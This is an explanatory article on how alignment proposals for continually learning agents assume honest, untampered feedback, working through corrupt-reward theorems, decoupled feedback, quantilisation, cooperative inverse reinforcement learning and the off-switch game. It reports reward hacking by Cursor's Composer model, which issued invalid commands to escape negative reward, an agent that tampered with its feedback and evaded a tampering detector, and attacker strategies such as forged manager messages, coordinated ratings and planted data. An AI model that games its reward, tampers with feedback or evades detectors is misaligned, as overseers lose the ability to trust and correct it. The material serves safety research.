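# Benign-environment assumptions in alignment proposals for continually learning agents

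## What a continually learning agent is and what it takes on trust

A continually learning agent is an AI system whose behaviour changes because of what it encounters after release. The change can be stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), in a memory of text, or in saved skills, which are procedures or small programs that the agent can reuse. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have mostly trained a model, tested it, frozen its weights and then released it, so people use the same model that was tested. Adding new knowledge to the weights requires retraining, which Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes as expensive and slow.

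Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems do what their designers intend. The abstract of the 2025 talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* points out that many alignment techniques assume a single unchanging model. Once the model does change, the benign-environment assumption also becomes relevant. This is the assumption that the sources the model learns from are honest, and that nobody has tampered with them or is using them to steer it. Authors sometimes state this assumption outright, but it can also be implicit in a definition, for instance when a proof treats a person's correction as evidence of what that person wants.

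*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) defines a narrower category. A self-evolving agent's updates must come from experience and have a lasting effect on its behaviour, and the agent must have some means of exploring or learning on its own initiative. A product that engineers retrain every night on user ratings could fail the last condition and still be a continually learning agent, because ratings from strangers change how it behaves the next day.

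### One update, step by step

Suppose a software firm supplies a furniture shop with a support assistant for its shoppers, and the assistant has to learn the shop's refund policy as it works. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) uses $\mathcal{A}_t$ for the agent at step $t$, which has four parts: the weights and other model parameters ($\Theta_t$), memory ($\mathcal{M}_t$), tools and skills ($\mathcal{T}_t$), and the workflow that connects them ($\mathcal{W}_t$). An update changes at least one of these parts.

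A shopper writes on day 40 to report that a lamp arrived with a cracked base. The assistant observes this message, the order record and the shop's returns page, which allows refunds for 30 days. It then acts by looking up the order and declining the refund. As feedback, it receives a one-star rating from the shopper and a message under the manager's name saying that the shop always refunds damaged goods.

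Now a proposal mechanism turns the record of the episode and the feedback into a set of candidate changes, $\Delta_t$. One candidate is a note in memory: refund damaged goods whatever the date. Another note is looser and recommends a refund for any late request from an upset shopper. A different kind of candidate leaves the notes alone and nudges the weights so that refusals become less likely. Selection and commitment come last:

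$$\delta_t^{\star} \sim \pi_t^{\text{evo}}(\cdot \mid \Delta_t, \hat{u}_t, c_t), \qquad \mathcal{A}_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}_t, \delta_t^{\star}).$$

A selection rule $\pi_t^{\text{evo}}$ picks one candidate $\delta_t^{\star}$ or no change. It uses an estimate $\hat{u}_t$ of each candidate's usefulness and a condition $c_t$, the evidence of safety and permission that a candidate needs to take effect. The operator $\mathcal{U}$ then commits the choice, revises it, ignores it or holds it in quarantine. If it commits the first note, the next shopper with a cracked lamp gets a refund on day 40, and so does every such shopper after that.

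The estimate and the condition serve different purposes. Chen and colleagues stress that usefulness in one case does not authorize wider reuse, and that a candidate that satisfies $c_t$ has met only the controls in force at that step. If no control checks who may speak for the manager, a shopper can set the shop's refund policy by typing the manager's name. A bad rule can also come from an honest remark. The manager may have meant only lamps, or only that week's delivery, but the note turns the remark into standing policy.

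### Rewards, reward models and regret

Updates to the weights often use reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions, receives a number (the reward), and shifts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, towards whatever brought more reward. Gao and colleagues write the reward as $R(s, a, g)$, a function of the state of the environment, the action and the goal. They count the user as part of the environment, so the person who supplies the reward is among the things the agent acts on. The designers care about the true reward, which is how good an outcome is by their intent. The score the agent receives is called the observed reward.

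People can't score millions of outputs, so developers often collect a limited set of human judgements, typically choices between two answers, and train a second model to predict them. This reward model then scores the agent's outputs, and systematic falsehoods in the judgements can carry over into its scores. Some systems train directly on user feedback, without a reward model. The code-completion setup in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* treats a suggestion the programmer accepts as a positive signal and one left alone for ten seconds as a rejection.

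Regret measures what learning costs. It is the total value an agent loses compared with a stated better policy $\pi^{*}$:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[ V(\pi^{*}) - V(\pi_t) \big],$$

where $V$ is the expected value of following a policy for one round and $\pi_t$ is the policy the agent uses in round $t$. If the shop's real rule would settle 950 of 1,000 requests correctly and the learning assistant settles 900, its regret is 50 requests. Everything hangs on which reward goes into $V$. Let shoppers' stars supply the observed reward, and suppose that shoppers like refunds: an assistant that refunds everybody has no regret at all by the stars, while its regret in true reward grows with every chat.

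The objective that Gao and colleagues set for self-evolving agents has the same gap. They look for the update strategy that maximises total utility over a sequence of tasks, and they allow the utility to come from the feedback itself. This is sensible when the feedback is honest, but when it is dishonest, the objective favours whichever strategy learns the false information fastest.

### Which systems learn after release

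In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the columnist Ross Douthat that agents "don't learn continuously" and run on fixed weights. He concluded that all copies are the same agent, so its alignment stays constant, and suggested that doing without continual learning might be one way to keep AI systems safe. That same month, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called current models largely "frozen" after training (Gaurav, 2026).

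Amodei's remark has held up fairly well as a description of the weights in large general-purpose assistants. Chen and colleagues still wrote in October 2026 that model parameters typically stay fixed after deployment. The clearest exception is Composer, a coding model from Cursor, which makes a programming editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from users' sessions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version for regressions, and releases it if the results look good. In a live comparison, the method raised the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Cursor had used the technique earlier on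 Tab, its code-completion model, so Amodei's remark was probably too broad even when he made it.

Research has gone further than products. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comments on a November paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a language model that adjusts its own weights; the researchers tested it by handing it a broken version and having it repair the error. Companies have reasons to hold back from making this routine. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* calls it a problem of trust as much as of tooling, and lists forgetting, rollback and poisoning among the open questions. (Poisoning means placing or altering data so that a system trained on it behaves as an attacker wants.)

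Learning through stored text has advanced much faster. OpenAI's *Dreaming* traces its history in ChatGPT, which from April 2024 wrote down facts mostly when a user gave it a strong cue, such as a request to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reads past conversations and composes memories without any request, and in 2026 it began to release a larger system on the same principle. Anthropic has built something similar for companies that run agents on its Claude models, and its *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that several agents can share. Agents at Netflix use them to carry a human's mid-conversation corrections into later sessions, which is close to the refund example, and Rakuten credits the feature with 97% fewer first-pass errors. Anthropic's own version of dreaming followed on 6 May 2026, according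 to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). It goes over past sessions, extracts patterns and rewrites the memory. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can let the changes take effect automatically or have a person review them first. Salesforce describes a related loop for business agents, in which the model stays frozen and an optimiser changes the system around it.

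So fixed weights no longer imply a fixed agent. Two copies of one model with different memories can treat the same shopper differently, so constant weights don't guarantee constant alignment when memory affects conduct. Memory and weight changes also differ in how easily a developer can repair them. A developer can read a stored note, trace it through Anthropic's audit log to the session it came from, and roll it back. Nobody can read a weight change that way, and it reaches every user of the new version. What enters one person's memory can also have a small effect on the weights of a later model. OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT* explains that the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on.

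### Five assumptions

An update improves the agent only if several conditions hold in the world outside it. Five of them are worth separating, since each can fail while the other four hold.

The honest-source assumption is that the people an agent learns from, whether directly or through documents they wrote, say what they believe. A shopper who tells the agent that a lamp is cracked, knowing it is undamaged, violates this assumption.

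The clean-channel assumption is that messages reach the agent exactly as they were sent. If the manager writes that the shop refunds damaged goods, and someone with access to the memory file deletes the word "damaged", the assistant learns a false policy even though everyone who gave it feedback was truthful.

Another assumption is that the data is unsteered, meaning that nobody chooses what the agent sees in order to influence it. This assumption is easy to miss because it can fail even when every item is true. For example, forty shoppers with cracked lamps might agree to ask a shop's assistant for late refunds on the same morning. The assistant handles all forty requests correctly, but may then conclude that the shop has no refund deadline.

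Slow harm is the assumption that a mistake does little damage before somebody corrects it. The shop loses one lamp through a single mistaken refund, but if the mistake is a note in a memory shared by hundreds of agents, the shop loses a lamp each time any of them acts on it, until someone notices. Faster updates do not guarantee that the damage stays small, because a five-hour release cycle like Cursor's can deliver a fault as quickly as a repair.

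The last assumption is that the evaluator is independent, meaning that whoever or whatever judges the agent's work is free of the agent's influence and doesn't share its mistakes. Anthropic offers developers a separate grader that works in its own context window (the text a model has in front of it), so that the agent's reasoning cannot influence the grade. The grader may still depend on the agent in other ways. Spiral, a writing product that Anthropic presents as an example, scores each draft against editorial principles and a record of the user's voice, both of which come from memory. If the writing agent could edit that memory, it could change the standards used to grade its own work. Developers can make a memory store read-only, which would prevent this, but a grader built on the same model might still share the agent's blind spots.

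### Four causes of failure, and how to describe an attacker

The assumptions describe what breaks. Why it breaks is a separate matter, and the remedy usually depends on it.

Honest error is the mildest cause, as when the manager misremembers the policy or a rater clicks the wrong button. If such errors are independent, more data will tend to average them out.

Strategic feedback is feedback that people misreport so that the result favours their own preferences. For example, shoppers who want their money back give one star to a correct refusal. These misreports don't average out, because nearly all of the shoppers lean the same way. But strategic feedback is at least somewhat predictable, and a designer who knows what people want can try to change what they gain by misreporting.

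Malice differs from self-interest in its target. The selfish shopper wants one refund and may not know that the assistant learns anything. A malicious one wants to change the assistant, and will look for whatever its defences leave open. (A fraud ring that trains the assistant to pay out does both, so the border is not sharp.)

The remaining cause is the agent's own influence on its feedback, which requires no bad actor. When training Composer, Jackson and colleagues at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so never received the negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers caught both behaviours and changed the reward. They argue that such tricks are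 harder to get away with among live users than in a simulation, and that each attempt works as a bug report. That seems right for tricks that annoy users, but the argument depends on a condition they state themselves, "If our reward truly captures what users want". Vetting the users would not have helped in either case.

Calling a method "robust" to malicious interference means little without a description of the attacker. A usable description covers the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and corruption budget. The goal may be narrow, such as getting refunds on one brand of lamp, or broad, such as making the assistant so erratic that the shop switches it off. Access covers the learning channels the attacker can write to. A shopper can send messages and ratings, while an employee might edit the memory directly. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the model, the update rule and any filters.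 The corruption budget is how much the attacker may change, measured as a share of the data, a number of items or a number of rounds.

The budget alone can mislead, because the damage also depends on where the bad ratings fall. Suppose 100 questions about refunds get ten ratings each, and the majority decides each question. If each rating has an independent one-in-five chance of being wrong, about 200 of the 1,000 ratings will be wrong, but the expected number of questions with a wrong majority is only about 0.6, with two or three more tied. An attacker who can choose where to put 200 false ratings needs only six per question to form a majority, and so can decide 33 questions. A fifth of the ratings are bad in both cases, so a guarantee that holds only for random errors at that rate doesn't protect against errors an attacker has placed.

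## Why an agent cannot tell corrupt rewards from honest ones without further assumptions

A learning agent has to work from the observed reward alone and, unlike the reader in the arithmetic about false ratings, doesn't know which rewards are false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that without some assumption about the corruption, such an agent can learn nothing about the true reward. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that its reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward for as long as the robot stands there.

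Their model extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning problem. It has a finite set of states (here, rooms), a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. Everitt and colleagues split the reward in two:

$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)).$$

Here $\dot{R}(s)$ is the true reward of state $s$, a number from 0 to 1, $C_s$ is the corruption function in that state, and $\hat{R}(s)$ is the observed reward. In the kitchen $C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged, while in the shower it turns every reward into 1. The robot always knows which room it is in but observes only $\hat{R}$.

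The model does not specify what causes the corruption. It could be a bug in a scoring program, a deceived supervisor or somebody who has hijacked the reward channel. Sometimes the designers chose the wrong score. In 2016, Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, earning a high score but losing every race.

Everitt and colleagues grade a policy by its worst-case regret. Suppose the agent knows only that its world $\mu$ belongs to some class $\mathcal{M}$ of possible worlds, and let $\dot{G}_t(\mu, \pi)$ be the total true reward that policy $\pi$ can expect there by time $t$. Then

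$$\text{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, t) = \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \Big[ \max_{\pi'} \dot{G}_t(\mu, \pi') - \dot{G}_t(\mu, \pi) \Big].$$

So a policy is only as good as its result in the worst world that the assumptions leave open.

### The mirror-world proof

By the paper's No Free Lunch theorem, if $\mathcal{M}$ contains every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, then any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

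The proof pairs each world $\mu$ with a mirror world $\mu^-$, in which the true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ becomes $1 - \dot{R}(s)$, so that good rooms become bad ones. The corruption function becomes $C_s^-(x) = C_s(1 - x)$, which flips the reward back before applying the original corruption. The observed reward in the mirror world is then $C_s^-(1 - \dot{R}(s)) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)) = \hat{R}(s)$. The robot sees the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both.

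At every step the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so over $t$ steps any policy's totals in the two worlds add up to $t$. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in $\mu$, and let $G$ be what the robot's policy earns there. Its regret in $\mu$ is $M - G$. In the mirror world the best possible total is $t - m$ and the robot earns $t - G$, so its regret is $G - m$. The two regrets sum to $M - m$, so the larger is at least half of that. This holds for every choice of $\mu$, and the greatest value of $M - m$ is the worst-case regret of the worst policy, so the robot's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

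Suppose the robot can spend 100 steps in the shower, with an observed reward of 1 per step, or baking cakes, with an observed reward of 0.8 per step. In one world, the true reward is 0 for showering and 0.8 for baking. In its mirror, the true reward is 1 for showering and 0.2 for baking. Showering for all 100 steps has a regret of 80 in the first world and 0 in the second, while baking throughout has a regret of 0 in the first and 80 in the second. Splitting the time evenly gives a regret of 40 in each world, which is the half referred to in the theorem, and no amount of experience will improve on it.

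Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since a class that includes every corruption function leaves no connection between observed and true reward. The result is useful because it shifts the argument to the assumption that supplies this connection. Limiting the share of corrupted rewards doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) derives a minimum error from two processes that have different true rewards but identical observed rewards.

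The same symmetry appears in the training of language models. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that learns from an unreliable checker of its answers. The paper defines $J$ as the share of right answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In the analysis, wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive, drift if it is zero and take over if it is negative, and experiments on Python programming with added noise showed the same boundary. Swapping the labels "right" and "wrong" changes the sign of $J$ but leaves every reward the same, so a developer can't learn from the rewards alone whether training is improving the model or ruining it. For ordinary faults, it is reasonable to assume that $J$ is positive. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that naturally leaky software tests did not make wrong programs multiply in training,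 although close to half of the leaked reward went to real bugs.

### Two corrupt rooms are enough

An obvious remedy is to assume that corruption is rare. Everitt and colleagues allow for a set of safe states that the designers have secured, and assume that at most $q$ of the remaining, risky states ($S_{\text{risky}}$) are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and stay in any state. Good states are common too: at least half of the risky states have a true reward of at least 1/2, at least three quarters have a true reward of at least 1/4, and so on.

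They then consider two agents. One maximises observed reward. The other treats observed reward purely as evidence, reasons with Bayesian probabilities about which states might be corrupt, and maximises the true reward it expects. One might expect the second agent to do well. It can fail as badly as the first, with an average regret per step of

$$1 - \frac{1}{|S_{\text{risky}}|}.$$

Suppose there are ten risky rooms, and after exploring them all the robot has observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. It reasonably believes that high readings usually go with high value, so it settles in the tenth room. But it would have observed the same rewards if only two rooms were corrupt, with the first really worth 1 and the tenth worth 0.1. In that case the robot earns 0.1 a step instead of the 1 available, so its regret is 0.9 a step forever. With a hundred rooms and readings from 0.01 to 1,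 the regret could be 0.99 a step.

Making the robot more suspicious doesn't help. If it distrusts perfect scores and moves into the seventh room, the corrupt pair could be the seventh and first rooms. The theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs strictly favour one room once it has seen them all, which excludes some nearly symmetric priors. It also concerns only the worst case. A robot whose beliefs match the faults that actually occur may do well on average, but an attacker who can predict which room it will choose needs to corrupt only two rooms.

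Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, also assume that true reward never differs between two states by more than the distance between them, and that corrupt readings break this rule more than honest ones do. Their algorithm removes the readings that break the rule most until the rest are consistent with it. In a small grid with two corrupt corners, a standard learning algorithm collected 48 units of true reward. With the filter it reached the optimum of 64, though it needed 1.8 times as many episodes as with honest rewards. A short circuit probably does produce readings that break the rule in this way, but an attacker who knows the rule can raise the readings gradually. If every tile is truly worth 6, readings of 7, 8, 9 and 10 on successive tiles lead to a false peak without breaking the rule. The filter only forces the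 attacker to use more of the corruption budget than a spike would need.

### Readings taken from other rooms

In the standard set-up, the robot learns a room's value only by standing in it, so it has no readings from elsewhere to check against a sensor that overstates that value. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback to address this. While the robot is in state $s$, it receives a reading $\hat{R}_s(s')$ about a randomly chosen state $s'$, or a blank if $s$ offers no information about $s'$. For instance, the robot might ask a person in the kitchen how valuable it is to stand in the shower.

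They show that several existing proposals work this way. In one version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a supervisor occasionally evaluates a situation carefully, perhaps once the robot is back in the lab. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a person's goals from that person's actions, fits only partly, because those actions mostly give information about nearby states. Another candidate is learning values from stories, which Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed in 2016. The agent learns what people value from novels, films, fairy tales and news reports, which describe events, actions and their outcomes. A story can be about any situation and the robot can hear it almost anywhere, so the robot can get many readings about the shower.

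The paper's smallest example has two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. A corrupt room can falsify any reading the robot takes while standing in it, while readings taken in a sound room are always correct. Suppose the robot gets ordinary feedback, which covers only the room it is in, and reads 0 in the first room and 1 in the second. The true values could be (0, 1) if both readings are correct, (0, 0) if the second room is corrupt, or (1, 1) if the first room is corrupt. The robot can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both rooms to be corrupt. With decoupled feedback, the robot gets readings about both rooms from each room. If it reads (0, 1) both times, those must be the true values, because any others would require both rooms to be corrupt.

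It helped that the two rooms agreed. If they had disagreed, the robot would have had two conflicting readings and no way to choose between them. The general theorem therefore uses stronger conditions. The agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that state from at least one safe state, or from more than $2q$ states when at most $q$ are corrupt. In the second case, at least $q + 1$ readings are honest, and because they all agree, they form a majority. If every state meets one of these conditions, the average regret of the agent that reasons about corruption falls to zero.

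The time this takes is finite, but the paper's bound on it is about 195 billion steps for ten states, five actions and at most five steps between any two states. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only if there is no corruption at all, because each state can be observed from exactly one place.

### The vote under attack

Everitt and colleagues justify the limit of $q$ by considering how sensors fail. Whether a sensor is faulty depends on where the robot is, regardless of what the reading is about, so it is plausible that readings are sound in most places and that engineers can ensure this in a few. They add that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably require other assumptions. An attacker seems to require them too.

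Suppose the robot observes the shower from five rooms, with $q = 2$. An attacker who controls three rooms wins the vote. The robot cannot detect this, because three false readings against two honest ones look the same as three honest readings against two faulty ones. An attacker who controls all five can make all the readings agree. The paper's impossibility result applies here too, so unless something limits the corruption, no agent can distinguish a world without corruption from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way.

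Stories are more vulnerable to attack than the theorem implies, because it depends on how many places the robot hears a story in and does not account for who wrote it. If the robot hears the same dishonest story in fifty rooms, it gets fifty false readings from one author, even though every sensor is working. Everitt and colleagues do mention that the selection of stories may be biased, and that an agent might seek out a state where it hears only stories of its own greatness. But their conclusion that stories can solve the problem "under reasonably realistic assumptions" is about sensory corruption and doesn't extend to people who write stories to influence the agent.

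Errors can also coincide without any attacker. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers, report a finding that nine leading AI judges carry about two effective votes, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Nine independent observers would outvote four corrupt ones, whereas two can't outvote even one. (The comparison is rough, since effective votes measure correlation and $q$ counts corrupt states.)

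A safe state removes the need to count, but if the agent always believes readings from the lab, an attacker who gets into the lab can set the value of every room the agent observes from there. The agent may also need the lab more often than the theorem implies. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker wrongly accepted answers containing the trigger word "python". The model learned to exploit this, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. In milder cases, where learning had stalled, using a perfectly reliable checker on every tenth training step was enough for the model to learn slowly. Preventing collapse required the reliable checker on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

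Everitt and colleagues also assume that the corruption function never changes, and they list corruption that varies over time or responds to the agent as an open problem. The assumption matters for an agent that keeps learning, because an attacker can supply honest readings until the agent trusts a source and then start to falsify them.

Later work studied agents that interfere with their own feedback. *REALab* (2020) introduced a simulated world in which the feedback is a physical object the agent can move. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used it to test a method in which the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. The agent performs one, asks its supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating. If the action it performs tampers with the feedback, the benefit goes to an unrelated action,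 so tampering brings no systematic gain.

The task was to collect apples, and the distance between two movable blocks stored the score. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes and earned an average return of 1.0. The two decoupled agents tampered in 6% and 12% of episodes and earned 13.7 and 11.9, close to the 14.8 of an agent that could not tamper with its feedback during training. Uesato and colleagues also tried penalising the standard agent using a trained tampering detector, but the agent learned to evade the detector and tampered in 84% of episodes.

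The method's proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues say that this assumption is too strong for many real settings and fails if an action can raise its own rating. An attacker would choose corruption that breaks this assumption. For example, someone who forges a manager's messages to a shop assistant wants praise for refunds and has no reason to praise everything equally. The method also assumes that ratings are accurate. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use causal diagrams to work out when tampering becomes useful to an agent and which designs prevent this. Such designs remove the agent's motive to tamper but do not change an outsider's.

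### Choosing at random among good options

When richer feedback isn't available, the agent can still optimise less hard. A 2022 theorem by Skalse and others, restated in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), gives a general reason to do so. A proxy reward is unhackable if no policy change that raises it lowers the true reward. The theorem shows that if the agent has a rich enough range of policies, the only unhackable proxies are trivial ones and ones that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. For a finite set of policies, an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists under mild conditions, but someone still has to find it.

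Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisation in 2015. The agent ranks the actions in some trusted distribution, such as the things a person might do, and picks at random from, say, the top tenth instead of taking the best. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the expected cost is at most ten times that of following that distribution.

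In their 2017 paper Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea to corrupt rewards. Their agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, picks one at random and stays there. In an easy environment at least $(1 - \delta)|S|$ states make the list, where $|S|$ is the number of states. At most $q$ of them are corrupt, so the agent gets a true reward of $\delta$ or more with probability at least $1 - q/((1-\delta)|S|)$. The best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}$, and with it the average regret is at most

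$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2.$$

With two corrupt states in a thousand, the bound on regret is about 0.09, while the two earlier agents' regret could be 0.999. Randomness helps because the attacker must place the corruption before the agent draws, and can easily predict which room will look best but not which of hundreds of good rooms the agent will pick at random. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the share of corrupt states grows, and the bound is 0.75 if a quarter of them are corrupt. An attacker who can easily create new states, for example by putting up websites, has some control over that share.

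Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, one to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, ended up on the corrupt tile. Its average observed reward was about 0.92, but its true reward never exceeded 0.04. With the threshold from the formula, 0.8, the quantilising agent averaged a true reward of 0.77 on the grid with four goal tiles but only 0.05 on the grid with one. The theorem requires good states to be common, which is not true of any of these grids, and the drop from 0.77 to 0.05 shows how much the agent depends on that condition. The quantilising agent's results also varied widely between runs (the 0.77 has a standard deviation of 0.32), as expected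 of an agent that makes a random choice and sticks to it.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compared quantilisation with full optimisation and with plain imitation of human players. Quantilisation has the best theoretical guarantee of the three when the score can overstate performance but can understate it only by a limited amount. If the score can understate performance without limit, only imitation has any guarantee, and that depends on honest demonstrators. An attacker who marks down good options can therefore defeat both quantilisation and full optimisation. In Carey's three simulated tasks, quantilisation always beat full optimisation, but it clearly beat imitation only in a hopping-robot task and did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game.

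Quantilising also needs a trusted distribution, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where one would come from. It adds that a quantilising agent has no special reason to keep quantilising when it modifies itself. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilisers also do badly in repeated games, and the 2017 theorem covers an agent that draws only once. If an agent instead draws at random every day from a list in which one option in a hundred is corrupt, it has a 63% chance of picking a corrupt one within 100 days. This does little harm if somebody can undo a single bad day, which is the slow-harm assumption again.

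## Learning values from what people do and when they intervene

Quantilising limits how hard an agent pursues a score that may be false. Another line of research drops the score and has the agent infer what people want by observing their behaviour, including when they stop the agent. Much of the theory assumes that there is one robot and one person, and that the person is trying to be understood.

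In inverse reinforcement learning, a robot observes a person's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. For example, if the robot watches a person fill a coffee machine with water every morning and wait beside it, it can infer that the person's reward function places a high value on coffee.

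The step from behaviour to reward needs a premise about the person. The strictest is that they act optimally, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call "demonstration by expert". A softer version allows for slips, and makes a course of action $\tau$ likelier the more reward it brings:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta) \propto e^{\lambda R_\theta(\tau)}.$$

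$\theta$ stands for what the person wants, $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the total reward that $\tau$ brings them, and $\lambda$ is how expert the robot assumes they are. At $\lambda = 0$ their behaviour is random and the robot learns nothing from it. When $\lambda$ is positive, the more reliably they do something, the more strongly the robot concludes that they like it. No positive $\lambda$ describes a person who knows the robot is watching and wants to mislead it.

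Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised a different objection, that experts make poor teachers. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is. In their cooperative version, a human and a robot act in the same world and both receive the human's reward at every step. Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability distribution over $\theta$ and updates it as it watches the human. Because they share the same reward, the human gains whenever the robot understands $\theta$ better, and so has a reason to teach truthfully without a separate rule requiring it.

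The paper's example is an office that needs paperclips, worth $\theta$ each, and staples, worth $1 - \theta$ each. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. When $\theta = 0.49$, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would respond to two staples by making 90 more, worth 45.9, and to one of each by making 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later.

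Suppose someone else takes the human's place in the game. The office values paperclips at 0.9 and staples at 0.1, but the person giving the demonstration wants only staples. They make two, the robot makes 90 more, and the office gets 9.2 units of value when it could have had 82.8. The robot has drawn the right conclusion about the person it watched, but the game assumes that this person's payoff is the one the robot is supposed to serve.

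Friendly people can also violate the premise that the human acts as an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward settings, and the robot had less regret when the human chose an informative path instead of the best one. They tell designers to expect experienced users to choose informative paths.

### Why a robot would let people switch it off

An off switch gives the robot a very short lesson, stop or go. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that is considering an action worth $U$ to a human. The human knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can bypass the switch and act, which is worth $E[U]$, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce its plan and wait. A rational human then lets it go ahead if $U$ is positive and switches it off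 if $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth $E[\max(U, 0)]$, and

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \;\geq\; \max(E[U], 0).$$

The proof is that $\max(U, 0)$ is always at least as large as both $U$ and 0, so its average is at least as large as both the average of $U$ and 0. If the robot thinks that $U$ could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better. This holds even for a robot that is nearly sure its plan is good, though it gains less by waiting.

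The argument requires the human's decision to depend on $U$. The robot has no reason to leave itself exposed to shutdowns that don't depend on $U$, such as lightning cutting the power at random. The same applies to a toddler's decisions, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. For adults, they use a model in which mistakes happen mostly when little is at stake. The human lets the action proceed with probability $1/(1 + e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. With $\beta = 1$, the chance of a wrong decision is 47.5% if $U$ is 0.1 and 0.7% if $U$ is 5.

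That seems a fair description of a tired manager but a bad one of an attacker, who has the most to gain from a false decision when the stakes are high. Those are also the cases where a robot using this model trusts the signal most.

### When somebody forges the signal

Let $U$ be +1 with probability 0.8 and −1 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Deferring to a rational human is worth 0.8, because the human stops every bad action. Suppose now that an attacker reverses the human's decision with probability $q$. A good action goes ahead with probability $1 - q$ and a bad one with probability $q$, so deferring is worth

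$$0.8(1 - q) - 0.2q = 0.8 - q,$$

and it beats acting only if $q$ is below 0.2.

This is a special case of a formula that Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues derived in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) for a human who decides wrongly with some probability. They show that such a human is equivalent to a rational one who has exactly the opposite preferences with that probability. Their formula therefore gives the same answer for a careless overseer as for a careful one whose messages a saboteur reverses as often as the careless one errs.

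Attackers may be able to forge only one kind of message, and the kind matters:

| What the attacker does, with probability $q$ | Value of deferring | Deferring beats acting if |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses either decision | $0.8 - q$ | $q < 0.2$ |
| Turns approvals into stops | $0.8 - 0.8q$ | $q < 0.25$ |
| Turns stops into approvals | $0.8 - 0.2q$ | $q < 1$ |
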